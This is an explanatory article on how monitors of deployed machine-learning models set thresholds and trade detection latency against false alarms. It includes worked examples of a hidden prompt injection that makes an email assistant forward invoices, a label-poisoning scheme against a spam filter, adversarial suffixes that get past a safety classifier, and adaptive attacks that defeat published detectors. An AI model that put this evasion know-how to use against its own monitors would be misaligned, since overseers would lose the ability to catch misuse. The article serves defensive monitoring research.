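# Detection latency and alarm thresholds in the monitoring of machine-learning models

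## What a monitor does and when the clock starts

Machine-learning models continue to receive new inputs after their developers have finished testing them. Some inputs come from people who want to misuse the model. Others differ from the training data because the world has changed since the developers collected it, and a few may end up in the next version's training data. Operators therefore run monitors, which are systems that score a model's inputs, outputs, internal signals or training data. A monitor can raise an alarm, a signal that something has changed or gone wrong and needs a response. The threshold is the score at which it raises the alarm. Detection latency is the time from the start of an attack or change to its detection, and much of the work of building a monitor is balancing that time against the number of false alarms.

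Statisticians were studying changes in streams of measurements in the 1950s, and computer-security researchers have worked on intrusion detection since about 1980. The monitoring of deployed AI systems is less settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still at an early stage. It defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of a system that has entered at least partial working use.

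### From request to response

Suppose a user asks an email assistant built on a language model to summarise the morning's messages. One of them comes from an attacker and tells the assistant, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest invoices to an outside address. The assistant reads this instruction along with everything else and prepares to send the invoices.

To catch this, a monitor first needs a signal, a measurable trace of what is going on. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three choices: its view (the parts of the conversation it receives), its cadence (the messages at which it computes a score) and its scoring function. Suppose the view covers the whole conversation, including the action the assistant is about to take, and the monitor computes one score per assistant message. On the paper's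 scale of 1 to 10, summarising a newsletter might score 2 and forwarding the invoices 8. With the threshold at 7, the monitor flags the second message, marking this one case as suspicious.

A monitor can use signals other than text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes, small classifiers that take the internal activations of Google's Gemini model as input. Gemini computes these activations anyway when it processes a prompt, so the only extra computation is running the probe. The paper also tests a cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a full language model classifies those in between. In testing, the cascade used roughly a fiftieth of the computation of the language model alone and had a lower error, although the error bars were wide.

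After a monitor flags a message, the service can block it at once, hold it for a person to review, or let it through and examine the account later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a July 2025 safety document on an assistant that browses the web and uses tools, describes a mix of these responses. To guard against biological threats, a fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether the response is safe to show. Separately, automated systems and human experts look for users to ban.

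The human stage has the least capacity. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes reviewers as often overwhelmed by the number of cases and the difficulty of interpreting complex policies consistently. According to Rao and colleagues, one participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly.

### Single inputs and streams

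The email monitor checks one input at a time and flags particular messages. Stream monitors instead compare recent traffic as a whole with a baseline, the record of normal behaviour, and raise an alarm when the two differ by enough. If the share of requests about bank transfers rises from 2 to 3 per cent in a week, each request may still look normal, and a monitor that examines requests one by one may flag nothing. A stream monitor can detect the rise, but its alarm does not identify the requests responsible, so somebody has to find them. It also needs several observations before the evidence is strong enough, so some delay is unavoidable even with a well-chosen threshold.

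Many monitors fall between these two designs and follow a single conversation or account. They are suited to detecting what Pramod and colleagues call a decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent.

### Adversarial inputs, drift and poisoning

An adversarial input is designed to make a model err or break its rules. The email with white text is an example of one type, prompt injection. It leaves two traces, the hidden instruction and the assistant's unrequested action. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors that judged the content of a conversation with monitors that judged the assistant's actions. On injection attacks, content monitors reached an AUC of 0.52 and action monitors 0.99. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. Part of the gap comes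 from the test's design. The harmless cases also contained the injected instruction, which the assistant had refused to follow, so the incoming text was of little use in telling them from attacks.

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. It can happen without an attacker. For example, customers who used to type short questions may begin to paste in whole contracts. The change then appears in statistics such as typical prompt length, and the monitor's scores may change too. Input lengths alone are not enough to determine whether the model's answers have become worse. Drift can also make the monitor less reliable. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes performed badly when inputs shifted from short to long, though they compared separate test sets rather than following live traffic as it changed.

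Poisoning is planting data that corrupts a model or monitor trained on it. Suppose the email service retrains its spam filter every Sunday on messages that users have marked as spam or safe. An attacker opens 50 accounts and uses them to mark 300 messages containing an unusual product name as safe. After the next retraining, the filter lets through any message containing that name but otherwise works as before. Until Sunday, the evidence is in the training data, as a cluster of similar labels from new accounts. After that, a monitor of ordinary traffic may have nothing to detect until the attacker starts sending messages with that name.

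### Error rates at a million requests a day

In this invented example, the email service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its reviewers can handle 500 alerts a day. An alert is any flag or alarm that reaches a person. The two thresholds compared below are also invented. The strict threshold requires a higher score than the other before the monitor flags a request.

Four fractions describe the result. They are calculated from the numbers of true positives (TP, flagged attacks), false negatives (FN, missed attacks), false positives (FP, flagged harmless cases) and true negatives (TN, harmless cases that pass). *SoK* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detection, also uses this standard notation.

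| Measure | In words | Fraction | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | flagged harmless cases out of all harmless cases | FP / (FP + TN) | 9,999 / 999,900 = 1% | 400 / 999,900 = 0.04% |
| Detection rate (true-positive rate, recall) | flagged attacks out of all attacks | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Base rate | attacks out of all traffic | (TP + FN) / all cases | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% | 0.01% |
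| Precision | flagged attacks out of all flags | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 10,089 = 0.9% | 60 / 460 = 13% |

Because harmless requests outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent means that the loose threshold produces about 112 flags for every attack it catches. Reviewers who picked 500 of those flags at random would find four or five attacks. Under the strict threshold, they could read all 460 flags and find 60 attacks. The strict threshold therefore puts far more attacks in front of reviewers, despite its lower detection rate. Starting with the highest-scoring flags under the loose threshold would amount to raising the threshold.

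Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument with similar numbers. He imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught all 20 records would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70 per cent reduces precision only from about 67 to 58 per cent, so the false-positive rate matters much more. Axelsson believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) judged that the problem remained two decades later.

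Because precision depends on the base rate, a figure from one set of data is a poor guide to precision on another. OpenAI reports a precision of 0.647 for its reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples, but the figure on live traffic could be quite different. Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, allowing false positives on up to 10 per cent of harmless conversations. That limit is workable for comparing monitors, but at the email service it would allow nearly 100,000 false flags a day, counting each request as a conversation.

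A monitor's measured performance also depends on whether data points or attacks are counted, and an operator who wants to know how many attacks it will catch needs the second count. Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2024), in *Detection Latencies of Anomaly Detectors*, tested a detector on recordings of attacks against an embedded transport system. The detector classified 93 per cent of the data points correctly but caught at least one point in only half of the attack sequences. Most of the difference arises because two kinds of flooding attack supply about 96 per cent of the attack data points but only about a quarter of the sequences.

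### Six timestamps

Puccetti and Ceccarelli define attack latency as the time from the beginning of an attack until its detection. Both endpoints need precise definitions, because an attack may begin long before it affects the data, and "detection" can mean either a flag in a queue or a person understanding what has happened. Six timestamps remove most of the ambiguity. The invented incident below uses the email service again, with a monitor that sends flags to reviewers and blocks nothing.

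| Event | Time | Since the attack started | Since evidence was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack starts: an attacker emails hidden instructions to 200 customers | Monday 09:00 | 0 | – |
| Evidence becomes visible: an assistant searches for invoices that its user never mentioned | Tuesday 14:00 | 29 h | 0 |
| The monitor flags the case as the assistant prepares to forward the invoices | Tuesday 14:04 | 29 h 4 min | 4 min |
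| A reviewer recognises an attack | Wednesday 10:30 | 49 h 30 min | 20 h 30 min |
| The security team identifies the source | Thursday 16:00 | 79 h | 50 h |
| The team contains the attack: it blocks the sender and deletes the remaining emails | Friday 11:00 | 98 h | 69 h |

The operator could truthfully report a latency of four minutes (evidence to flag), two days (start to recognition) or four days (start to containment). The four minutes depend on the threshold, the 20 hours between flag and recognition depend on the length of the review queue, and the 29 hours before any evidence appeared depend on what the operator chose to measure. A monitor that scanned incoming mail for hidden text would have had something to score on Monday morning.

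For an assistant that acts in steps, detection latency can be measured in messages instead of time. Pramod and colleagues follow one simulated phishing attack in which the assistant drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. They would give a monitor credit for a flag at message 25 or around message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an assistant that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the theft. The useful window runs from the first harmful commitment to the completion of the attacker's goal. In their benchmark, its median length was ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for prompt injection.

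An undetected attack has no detection latency, so the average excludes it. A monitor that catches only blatant attacks may therefore show a shorter average latency than one that also catches slow and careful ones. For this reason, Puccetti and Ceccarelli report the share of attack sequences detected alongside the average latency.

People often also use "latency" for the time a monitor takes to compute a score, which is different from all of these intervals. Scoring time matters when the assistant can't reply until the score is ready. If the email monitor takes 50 milliseconds per message, halving that time makes the service slightly faster but would barely shorten an incident that lasted four days.

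### Why a stricter threshold costs time

Suppose the assistant's search for invoices at 14:00 scored 6 and its attempt to forward them at 14:04 scored 8. A threshold of 6 flags the attack at 14:00, a threshold of 7 flags it at 14:04, and a threshold of 9 misses it. Harmless requests sometimes score 6 too, so the lowest threshold also produces more false flags. Puccetti and Ceccarelli write that a low threshold easily achieves a short latency but causes false alarms so frequent that the system becomes unusable.

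The best threshold depends on what receives the flags. OpenAI chose a threshold for its biology classifier that would catch at least 95 per cent of biology-related content, and accepted a precision of 0.737, so about one flag in four concerned something else. That precision is acceptable when the next stage is another model. The email service sends its flags to people. A threshold of 6 would detect a problem four minutes sooner, but if it raised the daily total from 460 flags to 1,000, the reviewers would fall behind by 500 a day, and after a week a new flag would wait about seven days for someone to read it.

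## Choose what to measure for adversarial inputs

A threshold can separate attacks from harmless requests only as well as the underlying score does, so the choice of signal comes first. A monitor can look for adversarial inputs in four main ways. It can measure how unusual an input is, apply a trained classifier to the model's activations, compare the outputs of two classifiers, or compare successive queries for signs that someone is searching for an input that works. Most of the tests below use images, where an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice and the model gives the wrong label. The email service handles text, so those results are only a rough guide for it.

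### Unusual inputs and internal representations

To measure how unusual an input is, the operator first collects harmless examples, converts each into a list of numbers and stores the lists. The monitor converts every new input in the same way, calculates its distance from the stored lists and flags it if the distance is too large. The numbers may describe the input itself, such as its pixel values or word counts, or they may be the model's activations as it processes the input. Activations from later layers tend to capture what an image shows or what a sentence is about, which raw pixels and letters do not. The method requires no examples of attacks, which is useful when the operator expects new kinds of attack.

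However, attacks don't have to be unusual. A scam copied from a real invoice may look ordinary, and the email service's most unusual message of the day may come from a customer who writes in Welsh.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found the same problem in images. One detector they tested compared the activations an image produced in a network's last hidden layer with those of training images that had the same label, and flagged the image if they differed too much. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it caught attackers who did not know about it, but those who did could still evade it by changing the digits almost twice as much, enough that people might begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the detector did not work at all. In 80 per cent of cases, the attacked photograph scored as more typical than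 the original.

### A classifier trained on activations

An operator who has examples of attacks can train a probe to recognise them. The operator first runs labelled harmful and harmless requests through the model and records the activations at one layer. A language model produces a separate list of activations for each token (a word or fragment of a word), so the operator combines these lists into one, for instance by averaging. Training then finds weights that give harmful requests a high score and harmless ones a low score. At run time, the simplest probe computes only the score s = w · a + b, where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant.

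A probe's performance depends heavily on its training examples. One trained on phishing may miss an instruction to forward invoices. Performance also depends on how the probe combines tokens. If it takes a plain average, a hidden instruction that takes up 20 tokens of a 2,000-token email contributes only 1 per cent of the result. An input that distorts the model's activations may also cause the probe to fail along with the model.

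The closest evidence on deliberate evasion comes from two of Carlini and Wagner's tests. Both detectors were classifiers trained on attacked images, and neither took activations as its input, so the results apply to probes only by analogy. When attackers did not know about the detectors, both caught about 98 per cent of attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, catching 70 per cent meant flagging 40 per cent of harmless photographs. Attackers who knew how the detectors worked succeeded every time on MNIST, with changes only about 10 per cent larger than they would have needed without a detector, and results on CIFAR-10 were very similar. Across all ten detectors in the study, those that relied on another neural network were the least effective. Carlini and Wagner found this unsurprising because methods that can fool one classifier should also work on a classifier and a detector together.

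### Disagreement between two classifiers

An input that an attacker has tuned against one classifier may have little effect on another. The operator can therefore run two classifiers and flag inputs with an unusually large difference between the two scores.

A single-author preprint, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), tests whether disagreement between two safety classifiers can reveal an attack. The classifiers score text from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The attack targeted a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, and Meta's Llama Guard served as the second classifier. An automated method appended 20 tokens to each of 100 harmful prompts to lower DeBERTa's score. DeBERTa then passed 49 of the prompts as safe, with scores below 0.5, although two of them had started below that threshold. The gap between the classifiers was wide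 enough to flag 37 of the 49. When Leong appended random tokens instead, only 6 of 49 prompts were flagged, so the signal responded mainly to the targeted attack and not to gibberish in general.

In another of Leong's tests, disagreement between two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, flagged only 1 of 50 harmful prompts. Thirty of the prompts were plain, and 20 carried suffixes tuned against DeBERTa rather than against either of these models. Both models judged the content harmful, with average scores of about 0.8, so their scores hardly differed. Counting the 49 unflagged prompts as missed attacks would be misleading, because a service could generally have blocked them using gpt-4o-mini's score alone.

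The two results are consistent even though the models differ. Disagreement helps only when an attack fools the main classifier but not the other one. If neither is fooled, the main classifier already blocks the input, and if both are fooled, they agree and the input gets through. Leong also attacked two versions of DeBERTa at once. Of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as harmful, 6 passed both after the attack. The sample is small, and two versions of one model may be easier to fool together than two unrelated models.

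False flags are also a problem. Leong set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the gaps on clean inputs, so about 5 per cent of clean inputs would exceed it. If harmless email requests behaved the same way, the reviewers would receive about 50,000 flags a day. A rule that flags an input when DeBERTa scores it below 0.5 and a general-purpose model scores it at 0.5 or above did better. With gpt-4o-mini as the second model, this rule caught 41 of the 49 prompts that had got past DeBERTa, and gpt-4o-mini scored only 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts at 0.5 or above. At the prices Leong recorded, checking a million requests a day would cost about $33, but it would produce up to 7,000 false flags, still 14 times what the reviewers can handle. Translating the prompts into Spanish reduced the number caught to 31.

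The general-purpose models mostly gave a harmful prompt the same score with or without the suffix. They were responding to the harmful request, so they worked more like a better classifier of harmful requests than a detector of attacks.

### The limits of judging one input at a time

By 2017, attempts to build image classifiers that labelled attacked images correctly had mostly failed, and several groups had turned to what looked like the easier task of detecting such images. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, with a stronger attack than most of the original researchers had used. Six were significantly less effective than people had believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present.

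They then tested an adaptive attacker, one who knows or guesses how the detector works and adjusts to it. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple images.

The most resistant detector ran the network about 30 times on each image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flagged the image if the answers varied. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95 per cent of attacks by attackers who did not know about it. It still caught 60 per cent when Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it, and would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. Their revised attack got past it 98 per cent of the time. The changes to the photographs were about five times larger than before, but people still could not see them.

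These detectors are now mainly of historical interest, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason to be cautious about their successors. In his definition, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust up to a distance of, say, 10 if it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance of 10, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From such a detector one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to a distance of 5:

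1. Run the detector on the image received. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within a distance of 5 for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved the original image by at most 5. The search includes the original, which the detector accepts, so it always finds an accepted image. That image is within 5 of the image received and therefore within 10 of the original. The detector never accepts an image under a wrong label at that distance, so the label must be correct. Tramèr also proves the reverse: a classifier robust up to 5 yields a detector robust up to 10. If computing time is unlimited, the option to reject therefore at most doubles the distance up to which a model can be robust.

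A classifier built from a detector is impractical to run because it has to search every nearby image, which is intractable for a typical neural network. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited more by a shortage of data than of computing power. He therefore suggests treating a strong claim about a detector with the same suspicion as the equivalent claim about a classifier. The claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined implied classifiers far better than any that existed at the time.

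An operator can apply this check to a vendor's figures. One detector for CIFAR-10 was paired with a classifier that misclassified 5 per cent of ordinary images. The detector missed up to 19 per cent of attacks within a distance of 4 and falsely flagged up to 20 per cent of harmless images. These rates add up to a failure rate of at most 44 per cent, which amounts to a claim that the system is robust on at least 56 per cent of images. By Tramèr's argument, that implies a classifier robust on 56 per cent of images at a distance of 2, but the best one he knew of achieved 10 per cent. The detector's developers had tested it against adaptive attacks, and Tramèr concluded that those attacks were probably too weak.

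The argument does not rule out robust detection, since a fast detector might exist even if the corresponding classifier would take centuries to run. An imperfect detector can also be useful, because many attackers don't try to evade it. The argument also needs a suitable measure of distance. Tramèr notes that it does not cover adversarial patches, which work like stickers placed on part of an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size breaks the rule that lets the two distances of 5 add up to at most 10. The email with white text is hard to fit in for a similar reason, since the attacker has added a new instruction and the result is not obviously a small step from a harmless message. Finally, the proof covers detectors that judge each input separately, so a monitor that remembers earlier inputs might do better.

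### Similarity among successive queries

Attackers who can't inspect a model's internals often have to find a working input by trial and error. At the email service, someone might submit hundreds of versions of the same scam to see which the spam filter lets through. The series is suspicious even though each version may look harmless.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a monitor for this kind of search. It keeps a history of recent queries for each account and processes a new query as follows:

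1. A neural network, the encoder, converts the image into a list of 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar lists to an image and a slightly rotated or brightened copy, and dissimilar lists to two different images.
2. The monitor finds the 50 queries in the account's history whose lists are closest to the new one.
3. It calculates the mean of those 50 distances.
4. If the mean is below the threshold, it flags the query and clears the history. The service can then ban the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which one gave the game away.

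Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1 per cent of the images if someone submitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set as queries in random order. At the same rate, the email service would get about 1,000 false flags a day. The real number could well be higher, because customers' queries are more repetitive than a shuffled collection of photographs.

The number of neighbours also affects the delay. A larger number allows a higher threshold for the same false-positive rate, which makes evasion harder, but the monitor can't flag anything until it has stored that many queries. Chen and colleagues chose 50 because the benefit levelled off there.

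In tests of two standard attacks, one needed an average of 325,200 queries to produce a misleading image and triggered 6,377 flags, while the other needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both triggered about one flag for every 51 queries. Each flag empties the history, and the monitor then has to collect another 50 queries, so it was catching the attacks almost as early as its design allows.

Even so, both attacks eventually succeeded. The monitor made them harder to carry out, because an attacker who lost an account at every flag would need hundreds or thousands of accounts for one image. When Chen and colleagues disguised the first attack's queries with changes such as altered brightness, the attack still triggered more than 100 flags on average.

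*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) presents a quicker monitor of the same name. It samples small pieces of each image and converts them into short codes, which form a fingerprint. It flags a query if enough of the query's codes match those of any one earlier query. Because it needs only one similar earlier query, Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. The exception, an attack that starts from a different image, took just under 40 queries to detect on average.

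Blacklight also rejects each flagged query instead of relying on a ban. It flagged more than 90 per cent of the queries in most attacks. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged under 2 per cent, about what one would expect from a design that flags one query in 51. The difference matters if attackers can easily open new accounts after a ban. When attackers carried on after being caught, no attacks succeeded against Blacklight, while 78 to 100 per cent succeeded against the older monitor.

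Attackers can respond by making their queries less alike, and the operator can then only keep up by accepting looser matches. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive a limit on how well this can work. In slightly simplified form, it is:

detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ R × M / (1 − false-positive rate)

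Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the random change the attacker makes to an image, M is the average distance between two harmless queries, and R is at least 1 and measures how unevenly the encoder stretches distances. To keep false positives low, the operator cannot set the matching distance much above the normal distance between harmless queries, and changes that exceed the matching distance escape detection.

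The formula helps little in choosing a threshold. As the false-positive rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the range in which an operator has to decide, the term in brackets falls only from 0.999 to 0.99, so the limit hardly changes. The experiments in the same paper are more informative. In tests of Blacklight and a similar detector on collections of up to a million images, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more harmless ones, and the trade-off worsened as the attack queries spread out.

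Harmless queries can also be very similar to one another, like successive frames from a security camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of camera frames, and it flagged all 100 in one set-up and 96 in another. Adjusting its settings eliminated these false flags, but Blacklight then caught only 53 and 41 of 100 attack sequences. At the email service, the equivalent might be a customer who asks the assistant to polish the same letter 20 times.

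Lee and colleagues therefore add a second stage. Once the monitor has found at least 15 similar queries, it examines the model's soft labels, which are its probabilities for each possible answer. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability of the original label tends to follow a trend, whereas for ordinary camera frames it should fluctuate without one. The monitor checks for a trend with a standard statistical test. In both set-ups, the combined method caught all 100 attack sequences and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. Detection took an average of 20 queries for small images and 45 for larger ones.

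These results are encouraging, but zero false positives out of 300 is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. Some harmless sequences also have trends, such as images from a camera as it gets dark. Lee and colleagues tested adaptive attackers only against the similarity stage, so it is unclear whether an attacker could also disguise the trend in the soft labels.

All of these monitors miss an attacker who trains a substitute model, develops an attack against it in private, and then submits the finished version once. Chen and colleagues accept that their method can't detect this and suggest combining it with a defence that can.

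### Matching the signal to the attack

The attack on 200 email customers in the previous section involved no searching that the service could have observed. Comparing incoming messages across accounts could still have exposed the attack, because the 200 emails were probably near-copies of one another. Newsletters are also near-copies, so the operator would need another signal to distinguish them from an attack.

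| Signal | Data needed | Earliest possible detection | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual input or activations | Harmless examples | First attack input | Attacks that resemble normal inputs |
| Probe | Labelled harmful and harmless examples, and access to activations | First attack input | Attacks unlike the training examples; inputs that mislead both model and probe |
| Disagreement between classifiers | A second classifier, and harmless examples to show the normal gap | First input that fools only one classifier | Inputs that fool both |
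| Similarity among queries | A stored history of queries; soft labels for Lee and colleagues' method | Second query for Li and colleagues, 15th for Lee and colleagues, about the 51st for Chen and colleagues | Attacks prepared offline; widely spaced queries |

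## Choose what to measure for drift

A drift monitor compares a window (a block of recent requests) with a baseline. The right quantity to measure depends on which part of the data might change.

### Inputs, classes and correct answers

The email service's spam filter could face three types of drift:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, customers start to receive whole contracts by email.
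- **Label shift:** the share of each class changes, but messages within each class look the same as before. Before Christmas, spam might rise from 10 to 20 per cent of all mail. A filter that misses one spam message in 20 would then let through twice as many.
- **Concept shift:** the correct answer changes for the same input. Customers who signed up for a daily newsletter grow tired of it and now regard it as spam.

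*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the distinction matters with a simplified model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from age alone. If the hospital starts to treat more young adults, the inputs change, but the predictions should remain reliable because the training data contain many young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. A standard test for changes in the data may still raise an alarm. If the new patients are much older than those in the training data, the same type of shift harms the predictions.

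If a new microbial strain is especially severe in children, the model's predictions for them may become wrong while the distribution of patients' ages stays the same. In a simulation of this case, a monitor that received only ages detected nothing, while one that also received outcomes raised an alarm.

Better tuning would not have helped the first monitor. If inputs have the same distribution before and after a change, so does anything a monitor calculates from inputs alone. The monitor is therefore as likely to raise an alarm after the change as it was to raise a false alarm before it. This also applies to monitors of the model's scores or activations, because the model computes those from the input. To detect a pure concept shift, an operator needs some information about correct answers.

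### Two ways to compare samples

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares two samples of a single number, such as prompt length or a classifier's score. For every possible cut-off s, the monitor calculates the share of values at or below s in each sample. The KS distance is the largest difference between the two shares:

D = max over s of | F_window(s) − F_baseline(s) |

If 70 per cent of baseline prompts have at most 500 characters, but only 55 per cent of recent ones do, D is at least 0.15, the difference at that cut-off. D is 0 for identical samples and 1 for samples that don't overlap. An operator who tracks 20 numbers can run 20 tests, but has to make each one stricter to limit the overall number of false alarms. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by 20.

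Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples of lists of numbers, such as activations. It uses a similarity measure that equals 1 for two identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both samples come from the same distribution, MMD² is close to zero. If recent prompts form a new cluster, they resemble one another more than they resemble the baseline, and MMD² rises. To set a threshold, the operator can pool the two samples, split them at random 1,000 times and calculate MMD² for each split. An observed value higher than 95 per cent of the random ones is significant at the 5 per cent level.

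Unlike separate KS tests, MMD can detect a change in how measurements combine. Suppose half of all prompts are long and half contain links. If the links move from the long prompts to the short ones, both shares stay at half and only the combination changes. The drawback is the amount of computation, because a window and baseline ten times larger require about a hundred times as many comparisons.

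In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an influential early comparison of these methods. They altered handwritten digits and small colour photographs, for instance by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class, and tested for a shift using 10 to 10,000 images. The best method overall applied a KS test to each of the classifier's output probabilities. It detected a shift in 47 per cent of tests with 100 images and in 79 per cent with 10,000. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because of the computation it required, and it had no clear advantage.

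The results were worse when only 10 per cent of the images had been altered. The same KS method then succeeded in 25 per cent of tests with 100 images and 66 per cent with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that methods for finding individual outliers might suit this case better.

### What a window can detect

Small shares of attack traffic are hard to detect because they can raise the KS distance only slightly. If an attacker replaces 5 of the 100 requests in a window, the share of values below any cut-off changes by at most 0.05, so the KS distance can rise by at most 0.05. In general, if a share ε of the window is attack traffic, the expected KS distance rises by at most ε, however strange the attacks are. It rises by less if their scores overlap with those of normal requests.

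The monitor has to distinguish this rise from chance. For a window of n requests and a baseline of m, the usual 5 per cent critical value, which chance alone exceeds in about one comparison in 20, is:

1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

At the email service, ε is 0.0001 if the day's attacks are spread evenly.

| Requests in the window and in the baseline | Critical value | Time to fill the window | Attacks in an average window |
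|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 9 seconds | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 14 minutes | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 1 day | 100 |

The window of 100 can reveal a sudden change that affects about 20 per cent of traffic, and the window of 10,000 can reveal one that affects about 2 per cent. Chance differences sometimes push a smaller change over the threshold, but attacks would have to make up at least 7.5 per cent of the smaller window or 0.75 per cent of the larger to raise an alarm half the time. Similarly, in Leong's simulations, a KS monitor with a window of 100 detected at least 80 per cent of the contaminated streams only when shifted inputs made up 20 per cent or more of the traffic.

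None of the three windows would reveal the 100 daily attacks. Lowering the critical value to 0.0001 would require about 370 million requests in the window and as many in the baseline, and the window alone would take a year to fill. To catch these attacks, an operator needs a monitor that scores individual requests or accounts.

A larger window also makes harmless changes easier to detect. Rabanser and colleagues compared the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers generally treat as random samples from one source, and found a highly significant shift. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, but they judged this difference harmless to the classifier. They also compared photographs of objects taken from one side with photographs taken from the other. The method correctly detected a shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

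### Leong's test on safety classifiers

Leong also tested a KS monitor on streams of prompts, using the scores of four safety classifiers: DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets:

- harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased
- prompts rewritten in Singlish, the variety of English spoken in Singapore
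- harmful passages placed inside long, harmless texts
- jailbreak prompts from public collections
- harmful prompts with suffixes designed to fool DeBERTa

Repeating this with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 prompts gave 800 test runs. After each prompt, the monitor compared the most recent scores with a baseline of the first 100 or 200 scores. Leong set the threshold from the highest KS distances in 50 harmless streams.

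A run counted as a success if the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8 per cent). In the other 106, it raised a false alarm before the shift, on the matching stream, or both. It eventually raised an alarm in every shifted stream.

With a window of 100, detection took an average of 39.7 prompts. The email service receives 40 requests in less than four seconds. However, every prompt after the start of the shift came from the shifted set, so about 40 per cent of the window was shifted when the shift was detected. A change affecting 1 per cent of traffic would shift only about 1 per cent of the window.

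The delay also varied between classifiers. Detecting paraphrased prompts took 28 to 35 steps using scores from DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, but 70 to 86 using scores from Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Detecting the suffixes took longest using DeBERTa's scores. An operator therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier applies to another.

The main caveat is that Leong constructed the shift. The baseline prompts were harmless and most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so the mix of classes changed along with the wording. A good safety classifier should give harmful prompts higher scores, so an alarm may only mean that the classifier is working correctly. Leong did not measure whether accuracy fell. The monitor also raised alarms in the tests with long texts, even though the software had cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless material in two thirds of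 them.

A smaller test shows the opposite failure. Leong streamed 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa. The monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs because the attack had brought the scores closer to the baseline. Most of the prompts scored about 0.01, much like harmless ones.

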